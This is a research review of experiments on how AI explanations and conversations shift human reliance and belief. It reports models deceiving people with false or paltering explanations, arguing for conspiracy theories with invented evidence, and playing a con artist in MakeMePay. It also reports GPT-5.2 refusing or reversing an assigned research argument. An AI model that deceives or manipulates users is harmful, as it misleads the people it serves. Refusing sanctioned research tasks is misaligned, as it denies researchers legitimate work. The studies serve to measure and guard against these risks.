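*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. Explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points. People followed right advice more often with explanations (74.6% of the time, versus 69.9% without) but were no better at overriding wrong advice (37.7% versus 40.0%). These rates give a *d′* of about 0.35 with explanations and 0.27 without, and the team found no significant evidence that the effect of explanations on following advice depended on whether the AI was right.

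People therefore became more accurate mainly by following the advice of a fairly accurate AI more often. Even the most accurate group, at 66.9%, would have done better by accepting every piece of advice. Following the advice more often would have made people less accurate if the AI had usually been wrong.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with 308 people and difficult factual questions. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. When the answer was right, explanations also cut the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2%, so they may discourage questions that could expose an error.

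When answers came without an explanation, links to sources raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. Agreement with wrong answers was also lower when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One inconsistent explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. The inconsistencies arose naturally in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

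Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the clearest benefit of explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI advice that was right 60% of the time. The group that saw only the AI's answers followed 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. The group that also saw explanations from ChatGPT-5 followed 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. Its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the group without explanations, and higher than the AI's own 60%. However, each group had only 20 people.

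Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit for visual puzzles. When 27 people solved these in stages, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Only their confidence increased after the explanation.

A plausible reason for the difference is that readers can check a verbal argument against the text of an LSAT question. They can also spot the contradiction about Brazil by comparing the two numbers. In the drug example, a reader who knows the numbers of heart attacks can check the 20% reduction, but even a careful reader can't tell from the explanation alone that the model invented the withdrawal.

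### Overestimating a model's accuracy

People may follow an answer because they are sure of it or because they have nothing better. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much people believed models' answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. The team compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see.

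The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the *N* estimates into *M* bins *B*ₘ by confidence, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The team measured discrimination by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. If a model is right 60% of the time, someone who estimates 60% for every answer has a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUC of only 0.5.

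With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates were less well calibrated than the models' own confidence, mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The AUC was about 0.6 for people's estimates and 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' confidence, so the models had information about their likely errors that was missing from their explanations. Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions, since the team included unusually many on which the models were unsure. Accuracy was therefore only 50% to 63%, and people may reasonably have expected better.

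A second experiment compared GPT-3.5's long explanations (median 115 words), its short ones (median 34 words) and a minimal version that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as AUC averaged 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the minimal version. Wordiness, which evaluators marked as the main fault in the CUBE explanations, may therefore make an explanation more persuasive.

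Wording that expressed doubt lowered people's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination were better. People still did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

### Warnings, highlighting and withheld answers

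In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways to make people more selective about which advice they follow. In a two-stage experiment, 400 people answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the LSAT advice right half the time. The control group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. The other groups saw the same advice with a disclaimer, advice with uncertain words highlighted in red, or reasoning that left out the final answer.

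The analysis covers only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. It divides the rate at which people adopted helpful advice by the rate at which they adopted unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means no discrimination. The LSAT results were:

| Advice | Helpful advice adopted | Unhelpful advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
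| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With final answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and withholding the answer both made people reject significantly more unhelpful advice. People also adopted less of the helpful advice, but that drop was not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (*p* = 0.04), but not in the estimation task. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio twelve times across the two tasks, so one result at this level is weak evidence. They warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

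On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they decided well. People spent far longer on the advice when the answer was withheld, but the ratio did not improve significantly. All three changes also lowered ratings of how helpful the advice was, so a developer choosing by ratings would have kept the ordinary version.

### Reliance as a stand-in for persuasiveness

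Higher reliance than in a control group is direct evidence that an explanation changed people's choices, but reliance is a coarse measure of persuasion. An explanation that lowers someone's confidence in a claim from 95% to 60% may not change their yes-or-no choice. Experiments that measure belief before and after the explanation, including those with deliberately deceptive explanations, can detect such a shift.

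A study has to report reliance on right and wrong answers separately, because a developer who tried only to reduce reliance would also discourage people from using right answers.

Even then, a correct decision can rest on a false explanation. A reader may correctly accept that the drug does not halve heart attacks, but only because of the invented withdrawal. This would count as a success in measures of both reliance and accuracy. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that addresses the problem by recording whether the explanation and the answer were each correct. This requires someone to check the explanation's claims.

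## Experiments on belief change with true and false explanations

In belief-change experiments, people rate how strongly they believe a statement, usually from 0 to 100, before and after they read an explanation or talk to a model. These ratings can detect changes in confidence that measures of reliance miss.

### The before-and-after design

Each participant rates the statement once. The experimenter then assigns people at random to a treatment group, which sees the explanation, or a control group, which sees something else or nothing, and everyone rates the statement again. Some experiments collect another rating weeks or months later to find out how much of the change lasts. The effect is the difference between the mean changes in the treatment group *T* and the control group *C*:

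$$\text{effect} = \left(\bar{y}^{\,\text{after}}_{T} - \bar{y}^{\,\text{before}}_{T}\right) - \left(\bar{y}^{\,\text{after}}_{C} - \bar{y}^{\,\text{before}}_{C}\right)$$

Suppose two groups both start with an average belief of 60 that the drug halves heart attacks. The control group sees only the verdict "false", and its average falls to 45. The treatment group sees the verdict with the three-sentence explanation, and its average falls to 35, so the explanation lowered belief by a further 10 points. Without a control group, a researcher would attribute the full 25-point drop to the explanation. If the averages a month later are 54 and 50, the groups differ by 4 points, so 4 of the explanation's 10 points have lasted.

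The control group also accounts for changes the explanation didn't cause, since some people reconsider simply because they are asked twice. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so many researchers compare the groups' second ratings, adjusting for each person's first rating. This estimates the same effect as comparing changes in ratings, but with less noise.

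Even with a control group, people in the treatment group may guess the purpose of the study and report the belief they think the researchers want. This is a less likely explanation if the change in their ratings lasts for months.

### Honest and deceptive explanations of headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, applied the design to short explanations. Their 589 participants each rated 20 true or false news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI and could then revise the rating, which gave 11,780 observations. Of these participants, 289 saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and the other 300 saw the label with an explanation. About half the feedback was deceptive, meaning it labeled a true headline false or a false one true.

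GPT-3, now a very old model, wrote the explanations by completing phrases such as "This is FALSE because". The team checked the facts and logic of each explanation by hand and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines, so people saw only a curated selection of GPT-3's output.

An earlier preprint of the work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives the estimated effects on the five-point scale:

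| Feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when an explanation came with it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The wrong label alone caused most of the harm, and adding an explanation increased that harm by a little over 40%. This is the relevant comparison for generated explanations because both groups saw the same wrong verdict.

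Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This result is weaker than it looks because the measure is the absolute size of the change. People who already lean towards the right answer have little room to move when an honest explanation confirms it, but plenty when a deceptive one pushes them the other way. The team had not preregistered this comparison.

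Some deceptive explanations had bad logic as well as a wrong conclusion. The team called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right, and invalid if the label could be right or wrong even if the explanation were true. In the drug example, "the maker later withdrew the drug" is an invalid argument for the verdict, since makers withdraw drugs for many reasons. "Both groups had 50 heart attacks" is false but would be a valid argument for the verdict.

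Invalid explanations lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points (*p* = 0.02), so readers seem to have discounted some arguments that did not support their conclusion. For true headlines, the estimate was −0.31 and not significant. If readers had discounted invalid arguments there too, their belief should have risen, so only the results for false headlines are evidence that bad logic weakens deception. Paying attention to logic also does not protect readers against a valid argument based on an invented fact.

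People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant to deceptive feedback. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

The preprint also covers trivia statements, and one of its examples has the labels backwards. It labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are in fact orange. Such errors matter because these experiments depend on correct labels, though the 2025 paper leaves out the trivia statements.

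### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues tested whether truth has an advantage when the same model argues both sides. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue, so that their belief had room to rise or fall. A model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation in which the participant could send up to ten messages. Afterwards, participants rated their belief again. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. An automatic fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

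| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the effects of arguing for and against the theory did not differ significantly. Among the newer models in the fourth experiment, the larger effect was sometimes for the theory and sometimes against it. The truth had no consistent advantage on average, but large changes in belief were more often toward it. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

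Costello and colleagues did not include a control group in the experiments because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who talked to a model about something else. If that assumption is slightly wrong, the increase and decrease in belief are less symmetric than they appear. Suppose that rating a theory twice lowers belief by 2 points whatever the model argues. The true effects in the first experiment would then be 15.6 points up and 10.1 down. The 25.7-point difference between the two groups would stay the same because it comes from comparing people assigned at random.

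Unlike the other three models in the last experiment, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when told to argue for it. It did so in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14.0 points as a result. Anyone using belief change to compare models' persuasive ability therefore has to check whether each model tried to persuade in the assigned direction.

#### Trust in the misleading model

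In the first experiment, people's trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued for the conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after it argued against it. They also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for those against) and the model that made them as more collaborative. One likely reason is that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the model that argued against the theory contradicted them.

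The second experiment gave similar ratings, but its difference in trust fell just short of significance. The paper is also inconsistent, because its pooled analysis of all four experiments reports higher ratings and trust for the model that argued against the theory. The safer conclusion is that people did not penalize the misleading model for misleading them.

#### An instruction to be accurate

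In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theory, 5.9% of its checked claims were false, down from 22.8% in the second experiment. The effect of these arguments on belief fell by roughly two-thirds, while the effect of arguing against the theory hardly changed.

Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had without the instruction.

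It could do so because a misleading argument can consist of true statements. The model picked suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion, a practice known as *paltering*. Across the first three experiments, even the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief in the theories by 5 to 12 points. A judge that checks each claim separately would pass much of this text. The drug explanation could mislead in the same way if it included the fact that ten fewer treated patients had heart attacks but omitted that 4,000 people took part.

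#### Corrections

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then received a correction. They read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and a new instance of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the earlier conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, ending 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails rose from 49 to 99 during the conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

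These corrections were made under favorable conditions, since they came within minutes, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and came with an admission of deception. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never get a correction, and a general fact-check a week later might be less effective.

In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the proportion of people who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for the theory had much smaller effects and never significantly increased that proportion, even with the three models that had raised belief by 16 to 23 points. So private belief can change with little effect on public behaviour, though this experiment only used mock posts.

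### Information density and the loss of accuracy

If people don't reliably notice false claims, a model may persuade them just by making many claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, talked to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Unlike Costello and colleagues, the team included a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

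The team gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and other techniques from persuasion research had smaller effects, and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point.

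*Information density* is the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76 but very uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Density also explained 44% of the variation in effects across all the conditions in the three experiments. Something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have caused the persuasion, because an instruction to use evidence also changes a model's tone and structure.

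Several of the settings that increased persuasion lowered accuracy:

| Change | Persuasion | Claims judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Choosing the replies that a second model predicted would persuade most (open models) | +2.32 points | −2.2 percentage points |

The instruction to use facts similarly reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions.

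False claims do not seem to explain why these settings were persuasive. When the team told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people more. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the team controlled for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of good ones and gets more wrong.

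### Checking 466,769 claims automatically

Hackenburg and colleagues had too many claims to check by hand, so they used two versions of GPT-4o. One extracted the checkable claims from each message. The other searched the web and scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The team counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of all claims did.

To validate the procedure, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in each of 198 messages and scored the claims' accuracy. Their averaged ratings correlated with the models' output at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

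These correlations are high, but they support some uses of the scores better than others. The team picked messages whose accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100. In ordinary conversations most claims are accurate, and the correlation over that narrower range would probably be lower. Constant offsets also don't affect a correlation. A checker that scored everything 15 points lower than a human would still correlate perfectly with the human, but it would put some accurate claims below the cut-off of 50. The comparison used averages for whole messages, so it provides little evidence about how often the checker is wrong on a single claim. All 198 messages came from the older GPT-4o, although the largest losses of accuracy occurred in other models.

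The procedure is therefore more reliable for comparing the accuracy of different settings than for establishing the exact figure of 81%. Even the comparisons depend on the checker making similar errors on every model's claims.

### Frontier models against expert persuaders

Belief-change effects have grown since researchers began measuring them. In Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, single messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 moved support for a policy by about 2 to 4 points, roughly as much as messages by ordinary people. Some of the growth comes from the move from single messages to conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than static 200-word messages in the 2025 experiments on political issues.

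The best recent estimates come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and fundraisers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model, and the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

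| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The models' own effect was about 13 points. The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this helped them only slightly.

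The models no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This is stronger evidence for the role of information density than the earlier correlations, because the researchers changed the models' output directly. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, since shorter and slower replies differ in other ways too.

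In September 2026 the team contacted participants again, a median of 10 months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Persuasion had faded less over the shorter interval in the 2025 experiments, where 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

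### Laboratory effects and the world outside

A 13-point change in a quarter of an hour would be extraordinary in an election campaign, and sceptics object that nothing like it has shown up in public opinion. Paying people to take part removes the main obstacle to persuasion, which is getting them to listen. Conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes. Moody's commentary on the study, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, argues that this may be far more sincere engagement than most people give to opposing views in daily life. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the same doubt about their 2025 results, since few people may choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot.

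The average effect across all voters depends on how many are exposed. If one voter in 100 had a conversation that moved them 13 points, the average would move by 0.13 points. At the rate of decay in the follow-up, about 0.02 points would remain ten months later.

Messages also have to reach people through systems someone else controls. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) studied advertisements written by language models and delivered by a real platform. Personal cues in the text could shift delivery towards the intended audience by up to 8%, but only within the limits of the platform's predictions of relevance. Survey ratings of an advertisement's appeal could also differ from what people did when they saw it. Akbulut and colleagues add that most experiments on AI persuasion have covered public policy, with participants from the United States and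 Britain.

The effect extends to real money. In its last experiment, the UK AI Security Institute's team gave people £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. However, a pound is a small stake, and about four and a half months later Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable effect on a new donation. They also cite earlier work in which a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a large change in belief does not guarantee a similar change in behaviour.

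Another reply is that people already have these conversations. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, some of them about politics, and campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A person who returns to the same chatbot every day might be nudged in the same direction many times. Researchers don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off, and this matters more for public opinion than whether a single session has an effect a point or two larger.

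The lack of a visible effect is also only weak evidence that there is none. Outside experiments there is no control group, so a gradual shift of a point or two among regular users would be very hard to separate from everything else that changes opinions.

The sceptics are probably right about scale, but this does not undermine the experiments' main result. A before-and-after study estimates how a conversation affects the person who has it. Estimating how many people have such conversations, and how many opposing messages they also receive, requires data from outside the laboratory.

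### Belief change and truth

Belief change is the most direct measure of whether an explanation persuades, because persuasion is meant to change beliefs. It does not measure whether the explanation is true. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants could also barely tell which they were hearing. The correlation was only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

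An experimenter could measure how much the invented withdrawal contributes to the drug explanation's 10-point effect by showing some readers a version without that sentence. If the effect dropped to 4 points, the sentence would account for the other 6. The result would be the same whether or not the maker had withdrawn the drug, so the experimenter would have to check the claim itself to find out whether it was true.

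## Automatic scores of persuasiveness and how well they match people

Belief-change experiments need hundreds or thousands of participants, so a developer who wants to compare fifty versions of an explanation will usually use an automatic score. Some researchers have checked whether these scores match people's opinions of a text, and others have checked whether they predict who changed their mind.

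### Four kinds of automatic scorer

| Scorer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | One text and a scale, or two texts to compare | A rating, or a choice of the more persuasive text |
| Model trained on human choices | Two versions of a text | How much more persuasive one version is than the other |
| Simulated persuadee | A starting belief, then a persuasive text or conversation | The change in the belief that the model states |
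| Outcome rule | A finished conversation with a simulated persuadee | Whether, or how far, a defined event happened |

An LLM judge needs only a prompt. When it compares two texts, their order in the prompt can affect the result, so careful researchers run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. A judge may also be biased towards text from its own model family.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, trained a scorer on people's choices instead. They took short texts from several domains and had language models rewrite each to be more or less persuasive. Annotators picked the version with the more persuasive language and recorded how large the difference was. Their agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. Pauli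 and colleagues trained a regression model on the 2,697 annotated pairs to predict the difference on a scale from −3 to 3. The model can score text from new language models without further annotation.

Such a scorer picks up patterns in its annotators' choices. For example, it may reward longer text, because length partly predicted what they chose. It also measures persuasive language, which is easier to recognise than persuasion itself. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to detect persuasion in human-written passages that models had rewritten to make the persuasion subtler. The detectors' F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was about 20% lower on average than for the originals, but the subtler versions may be no less persuasive to readers.

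A simulated persuadee replaces the participant in the before-and-after design, and the researcher gives it a role and a starting belief. In one test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, after the first and last of five rounds of conversation, the persuadee filled in a questionnaire about its intention to eat less meat. The main weakness is that models are persuaded too easily. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models persuade simulated people, therefore instructs every persona to resist. This makes the persuadee more realistic, but the amount of persuasion measured then depends partly on the researchers' wording.

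An outcome rule scores an event instead of a stated belief. In MakeMePay, a test from OpenAI, the tested model plays a con artist, and its score is the amount that the simulated persuadee donates. A donation is easier to score than an opinion, but the simulated persuadee has no real money to lose. In MakeMeSay, the tested model wins if the persuadee says a codeword without noticing the plan.

### Ranking rationales for a choice

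In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, an early study of persuasive explanations, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) gave nine models pairs of arguments on the same side of a controversial topic, such as two arguments against mandatory flu vaccination. Each model had to recommend one argument from each pair and give a convincing reason.

The team kept only the 30 of 400 argument pairs on which all nine models chose the argument that people had preferred, so every rationale for a given pair defended the same choice. Nine rationales form 36 pairings, so the 30 argument pairs gave 1,080 possible comparisons. The team drew a third of these at random and discarded those with a rationale that was incoherent or merely repeated the argument, which left 204. Three crowd workers voted on each comparison, choosing which rationale was more persuasive or whether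 the two were equal.

A rationale earns 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie. If *r*ᵢ is the rationale from model *i*, its score is:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[r_i \succ r_j\right] + 0.5 \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[r_i \sim r_j\right]$$

Here ≻ means "is more persuasive than" and ∼ means "is as persuasive as". Suppose three models must choose between the claims "the drug halves heart attacks" and "the drug cuts heart attacks by a fifth", and all choose the second. They give these rationales:

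- A: "Heart attacks fell from 50 to 40. Halving would have meant 25."
- B: "Heart attacks fell from 50 to 40, which is a fifth."
- C: "The second claim is more cautious, and the maker later withdrew the drug."

An LLM judge picks A over B and B over C. When it compares A and C in both orders, it picks whichever comes first, so its two answers conflict. Elaraby and colleagues count such a conflict as a tie.

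| Rationale | Against A | Against B | Against C | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | – | 0.5 | 1 |

The highest rank is the most persuasive, and a model's final result is its average rank over all the argument pairs.

Two of the nine models had no training in following instructions and produced so few usable rationales that the team left them out of the ranking. Among the other seven, all now very old, both the crowd workers and GPT-4 as the judge ranked Llama2-70B-chat first, ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 put 19 of the 21 possible pairs of models in the same order as people did (Kendall's *τ* = 0.81). In one of the other two pairs, it ranked GPT-3.5's rationales above its own, so it showed no sign of favouring itself on this set.

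The human ranking is rough because the 204 comparisons were spread over 30 argument pairs, so each rationale took part in only about two. The workers' agreement was also moderate, with an alpha of 0.56.

A judge can rank models well but get many single comparisons wrong, because its errors partly cancel out. In 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues rechecked how well judges match people on single comparisons, using 211 of the human verdicts that the team had released. The earlier judge, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the human verdicts with a kappa of 0.46. The newer GPT-4o reached 0.62, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.70, and gave the same verdict as people in 77% of comparisons. The two judges agreed with each other at 0.53, so GPT-4o was, if anything, closer to people than to the older model.

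### Why contrast made rationales persuasive

Elaraby and colleagues also asked what made a rationale persuasive. Crowd workers labelled whether each rationale was contrastive (it gave a weakness of the rejected argument) and whether it was novel (it added something the arguments had not mentioned). They then trained a model to predict a rationale's rank from these two labels and its length, and used SHAP to measure how much each feature contributed. Contrast contributed most, followed by length and then novelty.

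Longer rationales have more room for both contrast and novelty, so the team repeated the comparison among rationales of similar length. Only contrast remained significantly more common in the more persuasive group. The team suggests that weakening the alternative makes the choice easier to accept. This makes sense with two options, because a reader who learns only that the chosen argument is good may think the other is just as good. In the example, only A explains why "halves" is wrong.

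The ranking of features is less certain than the effect of contrast. The workers agreed well about which rationales were contrastive (alpha 0.82) but poorly about which were novel (0.31), and noisy labels make a feature look less important than it is. Contrast was also most common in rationales from Llama2-70B-chat and GPT-4, so its apparent effect may partly come from other strengths of these models.

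A follow-up experiment avoids that second problem by using a single model. The team told Llama2-7B-chat, which rarely used contrast, to write two sentences for its choice and two against the alternative. Its average rank rose from 4.31 to 6.65, compared with 5.15 when the model instead judged and revised its own rationales. However, the instruction also made the rationales longer, and GPT-4 did all the judging.

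Models that chose the better argument more often did not write significantly more persuasive rationales. With so few models, though, the test could have detected only a strong relationship.

### Scoring counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation might be that a loan application would have succeeded with a higher income. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025) had 206 people rate 30 such explanations on eight criteria, including satisfaction, feasibility and trust. Trust is the criterion closest to persuasion because it meant believing that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome.

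After excluding ten respondents, the team averaged the ratings and sorted the averages into low, medium and high. Language models then predicted the category, first without training on the task and then after fine-tuning on 80% of the data. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Test | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria, some explanations also in the training data | 63% | 85% |
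| All criteria, only new explanations | 59% | 81% |
| Trust alone, only new explanations | 50% | 50% |

The first two rows give the best model's accuracy, and the third gives that of Llama 3 70B. The 85% in the first row is inflated because a model could train on an explanation's satisfaction rating and then be tested on its feasibility rating, and people's ratings on most of the criteria were strongly correlated. The 81% is a fairer estimate, but it comes from only six explanations. The trust result therefore rests on six predictions, repeated over four runs, and only weakly suggests that trust is harder to predict.

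Averaging over nearly 200 people also makes the target easier to predict, because individual tastes cancel out. When Domnich and colleagues fine-tuned the model on single respondents' ratings, its accuracy was 87% to 90% for three people but only 66% for a fourth.

### Scoring explanations of recommendations

An explanation of a recommendation is meant for a particular user, so automatic scores are best compared with that user's own opinion. *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Recommendation Explanations* (Zhang et al., 2024) correlated language models' ratings with users' own labels. It also collected ratings from human third parties, which show how well an outsider can judge the explanations. The third parties matched users better on persuasiveness and transparency than on satisfaction or on whether the text fitted the user's interests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the last two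 vary more from person to person. The language models did worse than the third parties on transparency.

Researchers often use LLM judges without comparing their scores with human ratings. Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026), in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, had GPT-4.1-mini rate explanations of film and music recommendations from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They collected no human ratings, and GPT-4.1-mini had also written many of the explanations. Its average scores for persuasiveness and satisfaction almost always differed by no more than a few hundredths of a point, so both apparently reflected the same general impression.

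The study also included a recommender that ignored the user and suggested whatever was most popular. A simple template admitted this by stating that the item was popular. Another version came from a language model that knew the user's listening history and wrote in the voice of a music critic. For music, the judge gave these average scores:

| Explanation of a popular track | Persuasiveness | Transparency |
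|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.97 | 1.01 |
| Critic's voice, with the user's history | 4.36 | 3.40 |

The critic's version could link the track to the user's taste, although taste played no part in the recommendation. Yet the judge scored it more than two points higher on transparency than the template, which gave the real reason. Human readers might make the same mistake, since they don't know how the recommender works either. If so, the judge's scores would match their impressions well but would still be a poor measure of whether an explanation gives the real reason.

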